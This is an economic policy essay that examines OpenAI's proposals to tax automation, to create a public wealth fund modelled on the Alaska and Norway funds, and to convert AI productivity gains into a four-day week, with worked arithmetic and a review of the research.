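**A tax per robot** would require lawmakers to define a robot. An industrial arm is easy to count, but a software service that does both bookkeeping and translation isn't. A company could also reduce its tax by replacing five small machines with one big one. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys the research and includes scholars who expect such taxes to be difficult to define, administer and justify. South Korea's "robot tax", the first policy to get that name, avoided the problem of definition because it worked through a tax credit for investment in automation. An evaluation in the survey found that the policy might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

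A token tax would be charged on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers. *Position* (2026) argues for token taxes and says a major advantage is that they follow actual use and auditors can check them. But tokens are a poor measure of labor. A student's essay and a legal contract might use the same number, and a vendor could lower its count by packing more text into each token. Companies could also run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no vendor would count the tokens.

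**A charge on displaced payroll.** The government could require an employer that replaces a worker to keep paying the $15,300 once collected on her wages. In the example, this would repair Social Security's finances but wouldn't save the job, because the employer would still save more than $50,000. Companies could avoid the charge by waiting for people to leave and not hiring successors, and a new competitor that never hired anyone would owe nothing. Officials would also have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, a problem that Dynan and colleagues, discussing insurance for displaced workers, expect to be especially hard. If cutting a job becomes expensive, employers may also create fewer jobs.

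**An end to fast write-offs.** Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a summary of work by Acemoglu and colleagues, highlights a cut in bonus depreciation, the rule that lets companies deduct much of an investment immediately. This is the easiest of the four options to administer, since tax authorities already track these deductions. But it would not affect the employer in the example, who rents the AI service and deducts the fee like any other expense. It would raise the tax on investment in the vendor's servers, along with tractors, hospital scanners and other machines that help people work. The effect would also be modest. If the company with the $100 machine had to wait a year for its deduction, it would pay $1.91 in tax, in today's money, on an investment that breaks even.

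### How high a robot tax should be

Most economists' estimates of the best robot tax are low. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models workers who choose between routine and non-routine occupations when they are young and cannot switch later. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The best tax on robots in this model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the second decade, 0.6 percent in the third, and zero once the workers who chose their occupation before automation have retired.

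A government that wants to help routine workers can see people's incomes but not their abilities. If it is generous to everyone with a low income, some highly skilled people will work fewer hours and collect the same support. Taxing robots reduces this incentive by narrowing the wage gap between routine and highly skilled workers, so the government can be more generous. But generous support for routine workers also gives younger people less reason to learn non-routine skills.

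OpenAI has a different reason for taxing automated labor: it wants to stabilize the funding of public programs. Bill Gates has likewise argued that taxes on robots should replace the tax revenue from lost jobs. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Even if total government revenue does rise, Social Security could still be short of money.

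Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, two economists at MIT, reached a similar range by a different method. Their formulas require only evidence on how a technology changes the distribution of wages. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* puts the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* reports that the best rate may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. As a rough comparison, 3.7 percent of the $40,000 AI service would be $1,480 a year, less than a tenth of the lost payroll tax.

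Both studies are about earlier machines, and their findings might not apply to AI. In Rebelo and colleagues' study, the tax disappears because young people can train for work that robots complement, but AI increasingly does that kind of work too. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models this and finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start considering manual ones. That could happen soon, so this finding supports OpenAI's idea better than the older research does.

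How the government spends the revenue also matters. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a tax on capital, including computing power and robots, reduces inequality in the short run if everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. The reduction is smaller if the revenue subsidizes labor, and inequality rises if it subsidizes AI. OpenAI's wage-linked credit is a labor subsidy, so spending the revenue on it would probably reduce inequality less than equal payments would.

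### Taxing consumption first

Korinek and Lockwood think governments should replace taxes on labor with a tax on consumption, which OpenAI's proposals leave out. As labor's share of income falls toward zero, so does the maximum revenue that any tax on labor can raise. They would rely on the consumption tax at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces.

A steady consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. At 25 percent, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 and pays $20 in tax, whether the $100 came from a salary or from shares she already owned. Because the rate stays the same from year to year, the tax gives her no reason to save less. A tax on the ordinary return to capital does give her a reason to save less, because it makes later consumption more expensive than consumption today.

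This plan includes a token tax, but only on AI that people buy for personal use. Businesses would be exempt, as they are from value-added tax in other countries. The company in the example would therefore pay no token tax on the AI service that replaced its employee. The tax would raise money from AI without discouraging automation.

Korinek and Lockwood would introduce taxes on robots and computing power mainly at a later stage, if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvest what they produced. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. This stage is speculative and far from the economy of 2026. Taxing AI capital more heavily would raise more revenue at first but leave less capital to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. Under another plausible set of assumptions,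 it is 11 percent.

The main practical drawback of a consumption tax is timing, because an investor who gets rich from AI and reinvests everything pays nothing until she spends the money. Poorer households also spend a larger share of their income, so the tax needs to come with payments to everyone, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, or with an exemption for moderate spending.

### Can the government tax AI profits without deterring investment?

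OpenAI's phrase "sustained AI-driven returns" comes closest to what economists call rents, meaning profits above the minimum that investors required to invest. Suppose a company invests $10 billion and its investors require $1 billion a year. If it earns $3 billion a year, $2 billion of that is rent. The government could take half the rent, or in principle nearly all of it, and the investment would still be attractive.

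Rents are difficult to tax because a high profit may instead be a reward for risk. Imagine ten startups that each invest $1 billion. Nine fail and one ends up worth $11 billion, so investors as a group earn 10 percent, exactly the return they required. The winner appears to have earned a rent of $9.9 billion, the amount above its required $1.1 billion. A 50 percent tax on that would take $4.95 billion and leave the group with $6.05 billion from a $10 billion investment, so nobody would fund the next ten. The government could fix this by refunding half of each loser's shortfall, but the refunds would also total $4.95 billion, so the tax would raise nothing, as it should when there are no rents.

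Korinek and Lockwood accept that treating gains and losses equally is difficult in practice. Profits that last for many years are better evidence of market power than one good year, which may be why OpenAI chose the word "sustained". But a company can also earn high profits for a decade because it took a large risk at the start. If a government cannot tell rents from ordinary returns and cannot rely fully on consumption taxes, Korinek and Lockwood's model supports a higher tax on both than it would if there were no rents. The higher tax discourages some investment, but part of it falls on rents, and taxing rents does not discourage investment.

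Michel also wants to tax rents, at the same rate as wages, and he thinks existing taxes on companies and shareholders already capture most of them. Dynan and colleagues give him some support by estimating that unusually high profits are taxed at 28 percent, slightly above the average rate for the richest fifth. Their estimate makes it hard to claim that such profits go largely untaxed, but it doesn't show that 28 percent is the right rate, because a tax on genuine rents could be much higher without deterring investment.

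His stronger objection is that if America taxes chips and data centers, companies will build them elsewhere and American workers will lose the investment that raises their wages. Dynan and colleagues agree that when one country acts alone, the tax raises less revenue and does more damage because capital can move abroad. A planned data center is easier to move than a finished one, and patents and reported profits are often easier still. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to escape, which is why Altman suggested allocating his 2021 levy by American revenue.

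Michel also doubts that there is enough AI investment to tax. He cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year, which would not cover the federal deficit even if the government took all of it. This is a good argument against paying for a large welfare program with a tax on computing power. It is a weaker argument against taxing profits, which could grow well outside the AI industry if other companies use AI to cut their wage bills.

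### Rival plans

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, proposed a simpler change in March 2026. He would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and use the money to exempt everyone earning less than $100,000 from federal income tax. The exemption would cover more than 100 million people, according to *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Khosla estimates that people earning over $10 million a year pay 40 percent of all capital gains taxes.

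His plan would do far more for workers than OpenAI's credit. A single person earning $99,000 would save about $12,950 a year. But the exemption is from income tax, so Social Security would still lose payroll tax whenever a machine replaced a worker. A higher rate on capital gains also gives owners more reason to hold their shares until they die, when the gain escapes income tax. Zachary Liscow, a law professor whom Dynan and colleagues quote, would close that gap and also raise the top rates on personal and corporate income. He prefers these changes to new kinds of tax because they don't require an untested constitutional theory or complicated valuation of assets.

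Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had discussed taxes on tokens, robots and digital services in research from October 2025. Korinek and Lockwood had proposed studying these taxes. Anthropic acknowledged that the taxes would directly affect its revenue, according to PYMNTS. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader case for progressive taxation in January 2026. He told billionaires that it was in their interest to support a well-designed tax because they would otherwise get a bad one "designed by a mob".

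Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called in October 2025 for a robot tax on large companies that replace workers, with the revenue going to the people who lose out. His proposal is closest to OpenAI's idea of taxing automated labor, but he presented it as a demand. It would face the same problems of defining a robot and proving that it took someone's job.

Support for taxing AI does not divide neatly by party. Michel, who opposes the idea, notes that President Trump wants AI companies to "give something back to the public", while the former Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang favors a tax on computing power. But US tax law had most recently moved the other way. The 2025 tax package let companies immediately deduct the cost of equipment, research and manufacturing buildings, which lowers the tax on much of the investment that OpenAI's proposals might tax more heavily.

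## A public wealth fund that pays every citizen

OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people with no money in financial markets. Citizens would become part-owners of companies, whereas a tax would give the public only a part of each year's profits. Most Americans own few shares or none, and according to Gardels, the richest tenth own 93 percent of all shares. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, cites a 2024 government survey in which households in the top fifth by income earned an average of about $10,200 from savings, investments and property, compared with $1,300 in the middle fifth.

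OpenAI proposes that policymakers and AI companies decide together how to "best seed" the fund. It could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", meaning both AI companies and the many other businesses that adopt AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls the mechanisms vague, which seems fair, since OpenAI does not say how large the fund would be, who would run it, whether children would qualify, or when payments would begin. Depending on those choices, an American might receive five dollars a year or several thousand.

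### How much a fund could pay

The arithmetic is simple:

yearly payment per person = fund size × payout rate ÷ population

The payout rate is the share of the fund's value that it pays out each year. To last, a fund has to keep enough of its return to match inflation. If its investments earn 7 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, it can pay out about 4 percent a year indefinitely. Paying 340 million people $1,000 each costs $340 billion a year, so at a 4 percent payout rate the fund needs $8.5 trillion. That is about 11 percent of the value of all listed American companies in September 2026.

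| Fund | Size | Payment at 3% | Payment at 4% | Payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $3.76 | $5.01 | $6.26 |
| A $1 trillion fund | $1 trillion | $88 | $118 | $147 |
| Enough for $1,000 each at 4% | $8.5 trillion | $750 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| As large per resident as Alaska's fund | $42 trillion | $3,700 | $5,000 | $6,200 |

The top row shows the stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the US government in mid-2026. Morin (2026) values it at roughly $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in its March funding round. For that stake alone to pay everyone $1,000 a year, OpenAI would have to be worth $170 trillion, more than twice the value of all listed US stocks.

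Eligibility also matters, though less than the fund's size. If the $8.5 trillion fund paid only the 250 million adults that Altman assumed in 2021, each would receive $1,360. OpenAI's word "citizen" would also exclude immigrants with permanent residence. Alaska pays both these immigrants and children if they have lived in the state for a full calendar year.

### Four ways to fill the fund

If AI companies donate newly issued shares, their existing shareholders bear the cost. If a company with 950 million shares issues another 50 million to the fund, the fund owns 5 percent of the company, and each existing share's claim on the business shrinks by 5 percent. The government pays no cash, but the donors decide how much to give and may want something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance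 against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profitability. Young technology companies also rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to either sell shares to pay citizens or wait for dividends.

A compulsory levy paid in shares, like Altman's 2.5 percent, would fill the fund much faster because it would apply to all large companies. Five yearly levies would take the fund past $8.5 trillion if share prices did not fall below their September 2026 level and the fund sold nothing. If Gardels's figure is right, most of the cost would fall on the richest tenth. People with modest retirement accounts would also lose a little each year, and would get it back only once the fund began making payments.

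Tax revenue arrives as cash, so the fund could buy any mix of assets, but it would grow slowly. If Congress set aside $300 billion a year and the fund earned 5 percent after inflation, it would take about 18 years to reach $8.5 trillion. Congress could instead pay out the same $300 billion each year, or about $880 per person, starting immediately. With a tax-financed fund, people would in effect give up $880 a year for 18 years in return for $1,000 a year afterwards with no further tax. That is a good deal for a child, but a poor one for a 60-year-old who loses her job in 2027 and needs the money then.

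Borrowing the money would let the fund pay citizens right away, but it would add risk. Suppose the government borrows $8.5 trillion at 4 percent, which would raise the federal debt by more than a quarter of GDP, and buys shares that return 7 percent. In an average year, the fund earns 3 percent after interest, or $750 per person. In a year when shares fall by 30 percent, it loses $2.55 trillion and the government still owes the whole debt. Shares return more than government bonds on average largely because investors demand a reward for this kind of risk, which taxpayers would bear under this plan.

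### Alaska's fund and its dividend

The usual American precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the fund. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. The first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000. On June 30, 2026, the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

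Very little of the fund's growth now comes from oil and minerals. Royalties added $535 million in the year to June 2026, while investments earned $10.1 billion. The state-owned corporation aims to hold 32 percent of the money in listed shares, 20 percent in bonds, 18 percent in private companies and 11 percent in real estate, with the rest in smaller categories.

A board of trustees oversees the investments. The state legislature decides how to spend the proceeds and may draw up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, based on five years that exclude the most recent one. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports an average of $79.9 billion and a draw of $4.0 billion for the fiscal year that began in July 2026.

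Most of that money pays for state government. The draw supplies about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted revenue, and the legislature sets the dividend based on the money available. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people began receiving $1,000 each plus a $200 energy payment in October 2026. The $1,000 dividends cost just under $600 million, or about 15 percent of the draw. Sharing out the whole draw would have given each recipient about $6,700 but left a large shortfall in the state budget. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then as it did in 2026.

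### Norway's fund, which sends no checks

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. The state funds it with taxes on oil and gas profits, income from its own stakes in the fields, and dividends from the oil company Equinor. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

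Norwegians receive their share through the national budget. The government may transfer about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, which the IMF describes as the fund's expected long-run return after inflation. For 2027 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner of oil money, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal on November 25 added 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The total is 2.8 percent of the fund, or about $11,500 per resident, and pays for things like hospitals, schools and pensions. In the 2026 budget proposal, fund money covered 26.8 percent of spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*.

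The finance ministry is formally responsible for the fund and writes its investment mandate. Norges Bank Investment Management, a part of the central bank, runs it day to day. It aims for the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, according to its *Annual report 2025*. The fund invests only outside Norway, so politicians cannot easily use it to rescue a local employer.

Norway's fund also now earns far more from its investments than it receives in new money. In the first half of 2026, it earned 1,753 billion kroner and received 89 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Both funds can pay out as much as they do because their returns have compounded for decades, an advantage a new American fund would not have at the start.

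### Does a dividend make people work less?

Alaska's dividend is the best natural test of whether such payments discourage work, because it goes to everyone and has lasted more than 40 years. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted blend of other states whose job market had closely matched Alaska's before 1982, when the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

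Their explanation is that some people do work less when they receive the money, but everyone's spending creates jobs in local shops and services, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer instead used year-to-year changes in the size of the dividend. They also found that demand for workers rose and the supply of labor fell, but the net effect was a small decline in work in the short run.

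This is fairly reassuring about a payment of $1,000 or $2,000. It says little about one large enough to live on, which would give people a much stronger reason to stop working. The boost to local spending might also be weaker nationally. Alaska's fund earns money all over the world and spends it in a small economy, whereas a national fund that taxed or diluted American shareholders would be moving money from some Americans to others. (If AI does eliminate many jobs, a modest fall in people's willingness to work would matter less anyway.)

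### Why AI shares are different from oil

Senator Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents for his own, much larger fund. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, replies that these precedents fit poorly because Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind those funds.

The most obvious difference is ownership. Alaska and Norway own or control the oil in the ground, so companies pay royalties for public property. Shares in OpenAI already belong to investors, employees and the company's nonprofit foundation. The public would have to receive them as a gift, buy them or take them by law. OpenAI argued in 2025 that everyone contributes to AI's outputs. That is a moral case for a public share, but it doesn't make the public a legal owner or establish how large the share should be.

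Oil is also easier to value than a stake in an AI company, because it has a world price. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation comes from a private funding round, and a fund that tried to sell a large stake quickly might get much less. An oil field can't be moved, but a company can shift profits to a subsidiary. It can also issue more shares or lose its lead to a competitor.

The third difference may favor an AI fund. Oil states save partly to diversify. Alaska's fund buys other things because the state's economy already depends on oil. Most American workers, by contrast, own few AI shares and could lose wages if AI does their jobs well. A stake in AI companies would pay them more in that case.

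### If AI share prices fall

In *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, Joe Wilkins objects that the fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's boom-and-bust cycles. He would rather expand unemployment insurance or a basic income, and wants health care, food and housing that do not depend on the stock market.

Even a broad fund faces this danger. Seven closely related technology stocks make up about a third of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. An evaluator who reviewed Alaska's fund told lawmakers that moving it into the index would therefore be "irresponsible" and warned of a 40 percent fall, according to KMXT's *Alaska Permanent Fund's performance compares favorably to peers, evaluators tell lawmakers* (2026). Norway's fund holds somewhat less in big technology stocks than its benchmark does. Its deputy chief, Trond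 Grande, said in October that a backlash against AI or an accident that slowed AI adoption would hit share markets, though he did not see a systemic risk, according to CFi.CN's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元* (2026).

A fund can spread the effect of a crash over several years by basing payments on its average value. Suppose it pays each person $1,000 a year, set at 4 percent of the fund's current value per person, and its assets fall by 40 percent. The payment drops to $600. With a five-year average, the payment drops to $920 in the first year that counts the fall, and reaches $600 only after five years without a recovery. But $920 is about 6 percent of the fund's reduced value per person, so the fund sells more shares while prices are low and has less left for later payments.

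Cautious investing can also reduce returns. Alaska's fund has held relatively few expensive software and technology stocks, and it returned 6.63 percent in the second half of 2025, compared with 7.30 percent for a passive index.

The best reply to Wilkins is that AI shares work as insurance. If AI disappoints, payments fall, but people are more likely to keep their jobs. This insurance can fail if a stock market crash causes a recession, because people then lose their jobs and the payment together. It can also fail if AI replaces many workers while competition between developers keeps AI prices, and therefore profits, low. The gains would then go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers. This is a good reason for the fund to own shares in those businesses as well, as OpenAI suggests.

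A fund could also pay for services, as Wilkins prefers. Norway spends its fund's returns this way, but its budget is still exposed to the stock market. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports a debate about whether Norway needs an additional spending rule, because the fund finances a growing share of public spending and the risk of a sudden fall in its value is rising.

### Could politicians raid or steer it?

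Alaska's politicians have left the fund's principal alone but have taken much of the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment to help close a budget gap. A 2017 state supreme court ruling and later legislation made dividends depend on a yearly vote, though state law still includes a formula for calculating them, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

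Up to mid-2018, the fund had paid out about $25 billion, $24.4 billion of it as dividends. Total dividends since 1982 had reached close to $32 billion by the fall of 2026, according to Commonwealth North (2026), an Alaskan policy forum. So only about $7.6 billion has gone to dividends since mid-2018, roughly a quarter of what the state has drawn from the fund over that time.

Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, argues that cutting them is the wrong way to fund government because it hurts middle- and lower-income families most. Such cuts do take a larger share of income from poorer families. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but 1 percent of a $400,000 income. Still, money paid out as dividends can't be spent on schools and roads, which some voters would choose instead.

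Future Alaskans have even less protection than current ones. The legislature is supposed to move enough earnings into the principal each year to keep up with inflation, but it didn't in the year to June 2026, when the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation estimated that doing so would cost $1.5 billion. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) notes that this was the second year in a row. The fund's trustees have asked for stronger constitutional protection, and the corporation says they and their advisers unanimously consider this the most urgent issue. Norway's governments have mostly respected its 3 percent limit, even though it is only a guideline that parliament could abandon. A legal limit therefore isn't always necessary, but Congress would be unwise to count on the same restraint in the United States.

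Another risk is that the government would steer the companies the fund owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with major control over AI companies would also have a reason never to let them fail. Kimball is criticizing Sanders's plan, but a smaller fund would create a milder version of the same incentive, since voters' checks would shrink whenever AI shares fell. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the fund to a broad index and giving it no votes at company meetings. It could not easily copy Norway's strongest safeguard, investing only abroad, because the fund is meant to own American AI companies.

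In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (*The Nation*, 2026), Wilkins and Tucker argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Altman made a similar argument in 2021, when he hoped that citizens who owned shares would want companies to do well. But owning shares could also lead citizens to oppose safety rules that lowered the share price.

### Payments after the jobs have gone

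The fund's greatest weakness is how long it would take to pay meaningful dividends. Even with a large oil field, Alaska paid its first dividend five years after its first deposit. A fund that relied on donated shares would pay each citizen only a few dollars a year for many years, and a tax-financed fund would need most of two decades to reach $1,000 a year. Even then, the payment would replace only one-sixtieth of the salary of someone who lost a $60,000 job, and a neighbor whose job was safe would receive the same amount.

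Supporters could answer that payments can start early with tax money or borrowing, at the costs already described. A better answer is that the fund is meant to give people a permanent share of ownership, which they will need if income moves permanently from wages to ownership, and which unemployment benefits cannot provide. OpenAI separately proposes automatic safety nets for people who lose work. The objection is therefore strong against a fund that replaces those programs but much weaker if the fund supplements them.

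Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" in his September 2025 plan, *AI for America*. Leading AI companies would pay into the fund, which would spend the money on infrastructure and on retraining and other support for workers, instead of building up assets to pay everyone. The difference matters most when the sums are small. If companies contributed $10 billion a year, dividing the money equally would give each person $29, while the same amount would buy $20,000 of training for each of 500,000 people. Kelly's design would help people sooner than a wealth fund if the training led to jobs. But it would not give citizens any ownership, and its income would stop if the companies stopped paying.

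The 2025 tax law creates individual "Trump accounts" instead of a common fund. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028 and invests it in a fund of mostly American shares, which the child generally cannot touch before turning 18. At 5 percent a year after inflation, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 in today's money by then. Individual accounts are harder for politicians to raid than a common pool because each one has an owner, but these deposits don't help today's adults who lose their jobs.

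The closest forerunner of OpenAI's idea is probably *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018) by Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project. It proposes a national fund that would give each adult one share that pays a yearly dividend and can't be sold. Its options for financing the fund include donations, levies on companies and buying assets with borrowed money.

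## A four-day week paid for by AI productivity

Under OpenAI's "efficiency dividend", a company that saves work or money with AI would pass part of the gain to its staff as free time or better benefits. This could reach people sooner than a national wealth fund, which would take years to pay them much, but it would only help those who still have a job.

OpenAI wants to "incentivize employers and unions" to try a 32-hour or four-day week for a limited period without cutting pay, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. Output and service would have to stay at the same level. If they did, the hours saved could become a permanent shorter week, "bankable paid time off" that people save up and use later, or both, NDTV reports. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes the same bargain as 100:80:100, meaning 100 percent of the pay for 80 percent of the time and 100 percent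 of the output.

Companies could also pay the dividend as "benefits bonuses" linked to productivity. The Decoder lists pensions, health care and childcare as areas where companies should spend more. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* quotes a passage saying they would do so when "routine workload declines and operating costs fall". None of these accounts mentions a minimum share for staff, or anyone who would check whether costs had fallen.

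### Who would pay

The employer would pay for the shorter week. A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours gets $25 an hour. If she works 32 hours for the same weekly pay, she gets $31.25 an hour, a 25 percent raise. If she produces as much as before, her employer still pays the same wages for each unit of output. If she produces less, the employer absorbs the loss or charges customers more. A public incentive would shift some of the cost to taxpayers, but OpenAI's passage does not specify the incentive.

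Nothing in the proposal would oblige an employer to take part, and a company with more productive staff has more profitable options. Take one with 100 employees who each cost $100,000 a year, and assume that AI raises their output per hour by 25 percent at no charge. The company could:

- put everyone on 32 hours, with the same output and the same $10 million payroll;
- keep everyone on 40 hours and produce 25 percent more for the same payroll;
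- lay off 20 people and produce the old output with a payroll of $8 million.

Compared with the layoffs, the four-day week costs the owners $2 million a year before tax, or $20,000 for each of the 100 employees. An incentive would have to cover that difference, minus whatever the company gains from easier hiring and lower turnover. If the company can sell the extra output at a good price, the second option may be the most attractive.

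### How much more productive workers would have to be

To keep output constant, output per hour has to rise by the old hours divided by the new hours, minus one. For OpenAI's target that is 40 ÷ 32 − 1, or 25 percent. Smaller cuts need much less:

| New week, down from 40 hours | Extra output per hour needed |
|---|---|
| 39 hours | 2.6% |
| 38 hours | 5.3% |
| 37 hours | 8.1% |
| 36 hours | 11.1% |
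| 35 hours | 14.3% |
| 32 hours | 25.0% |

This is the gain across the whole job, so a tool that speeds up only some tasks must speed them up by more. If AI doubles the speed of those tasks, they must take up 40 percent of the week to free a full day. If it triples their speed, they must take up 30 percent.

OpenAI's September 2026 paper for the G20 cites a randomized trial in which AI saved about 6,000 office workers roughly three hours of email a week, enough to shorten a 40-hour week to 37. The figure comes from an early version of the study, and the researchers have since revised it. The current version, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A random half got Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, document and meeting software they already used. In the second half of the six-month trial,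 the 80 percent who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. A four-day week would require saving eight hours, four times as much.

In an intermediate version from May 2025, people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, but the average across everyone offered it was only 1.3. Participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial, so AI would have to eliminate about two-thirds of that time to free a whole day.

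Time in meetings did not change, although that was where people used the tool most. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can change their email habits alone but need their coworkers' cooperation to change meetings. The median participant had one close coworker with the tool. The trial ended in October 2024, before companies had AI agents that could do much of a job by themselves, so it probably understates how much time AI could save in late 2026.

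A saving of two hours a week is better suited to bankable leave than to a four-day week. Over 48 working weeks, it adds up to 96 hours, or 12 extra eight-hour days off a year. An employer could instead provide the same gain as benefits, worth $5,000 a year for someone earning $100,000 for a 40-hour week.

### What the trials of shorter weeks measured

Iceland ran the best-known early trials between 2015 and 2019, after talks between public employers and unions. About 2,500 people took part, in workplaces from police stations to museums, according to *On Firmer Ground* (2024) by the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank. *Going Public* (2021), an earlier report by Autonomy and an Icelandic association, describes a week of 35 or 36 hours on full pay and calls the trials "an overwhelming success".

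In Iceland's trial, 61 of the 66 workplaces cut their week by only one to three hours, according to The Conversation's *The success of Iceland’s four-day week trial has been greatly overstated*. Many news outlets wrongly reported this as a four-day week. From 40 hours, such a cut requires about 3 to 8 percent more output per hour to keep total output the same. The workplaces had also volunteered, so their staff had a reason to make the trial succeed.

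Even so, the finding that services held up is useful. Staff at a government contact center on shorter hours answered 93 percent of calls, compared with 85 percent at a center that kept its old hours, according to Government Transformation's *Public sector trials 4-day week successfully in Iceland*. Calls answered are a better measure than a manager's impression, but this is only one pair of centers, and other differences between them could explain the gap.

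The British pilot of 2022 came closer to OpenAI's idea. After two months of workshops and coaching, 61 companies and nonprofits with about 2,900 staff cut working time from June to December while keeping pay at 100 percent. *The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) found that the average week fell from 38 hours to 34. Some organizations cut less than a full day, and in others people still worked on their day off. Maintaining output in 34 hours instead of 38 takes 12 percent more output per hour, about half of what OpenAI's target requires.

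It is unclear whether the companies achieved that 12 percent. They kept such different records that the researchers did not collect a common measure of productivity and relied mainly on revenue. Revenue rose 1.4 percent over the six months in the 23 companies that supplied enough data. UK prices were rising by around 10 percent a year at the time, so revenue after inflation probably fell. A separate group of 24 companies reported 35 percent more revenue than in an earlier period, usually the second half of 2021, but the pandemic recovery and ordinary growth could explain much of that. Companies rated the trial's effect on productivity at an average of 7.5 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

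The companies' later decisions are more persuasive. At least 54 of the 61 still had the policy a year later, and at least 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). Managers could see their own accounts, and few would have kept a policy that was badly hurting the business. Among employees, 71 percent reported less burnout, and 15 percent said no amount of money would make them accept a five-day week again. Some employers could therefore offer the shorter week in place of a raise.

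But these employers already wanted a shorter week, and they were not typical. Two-thirds had 25 employees or fewer, and marketing and professional services were the largest groups. Nine of the 70 organizations that first signed up never started, most often because they felt unprepared. Autonomy was not a neutral evaluator, because it helped recruit the participants and advises employers on shorter hours. However, academics at Boston College and Cambridge ran the surveys and interviews.

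A few of the British companies tested something like OpenAI's condition that output must not fall. Each department had to meet agreed targets to keep its day off, and managers suspended the day off for some departments during the pilot. Staff there found it harder to plan regular activities for it. Companies also had to decide what "no loss in pay" meant for part-timers. Someone already working 32 hours for 80 percent of a full salary would otherwise earn less than colleagues now working the same hours for full pay. Some companies gave part-timers a raise to match, and others cut their hours in proportion or left them out of the pilot.

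*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*, by Fan, Schor and colleagues, is the largest study. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in July 2025. It covers 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries. Britain is one of them, and the same Boston College team surveyed staff in the 2022 pilot, so the two studies probably overlap. After six months, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Cara's *New study bolsters public health case for a four-day work week* reports that the improvement was clearest among people who had cut their week by eight hours or more.

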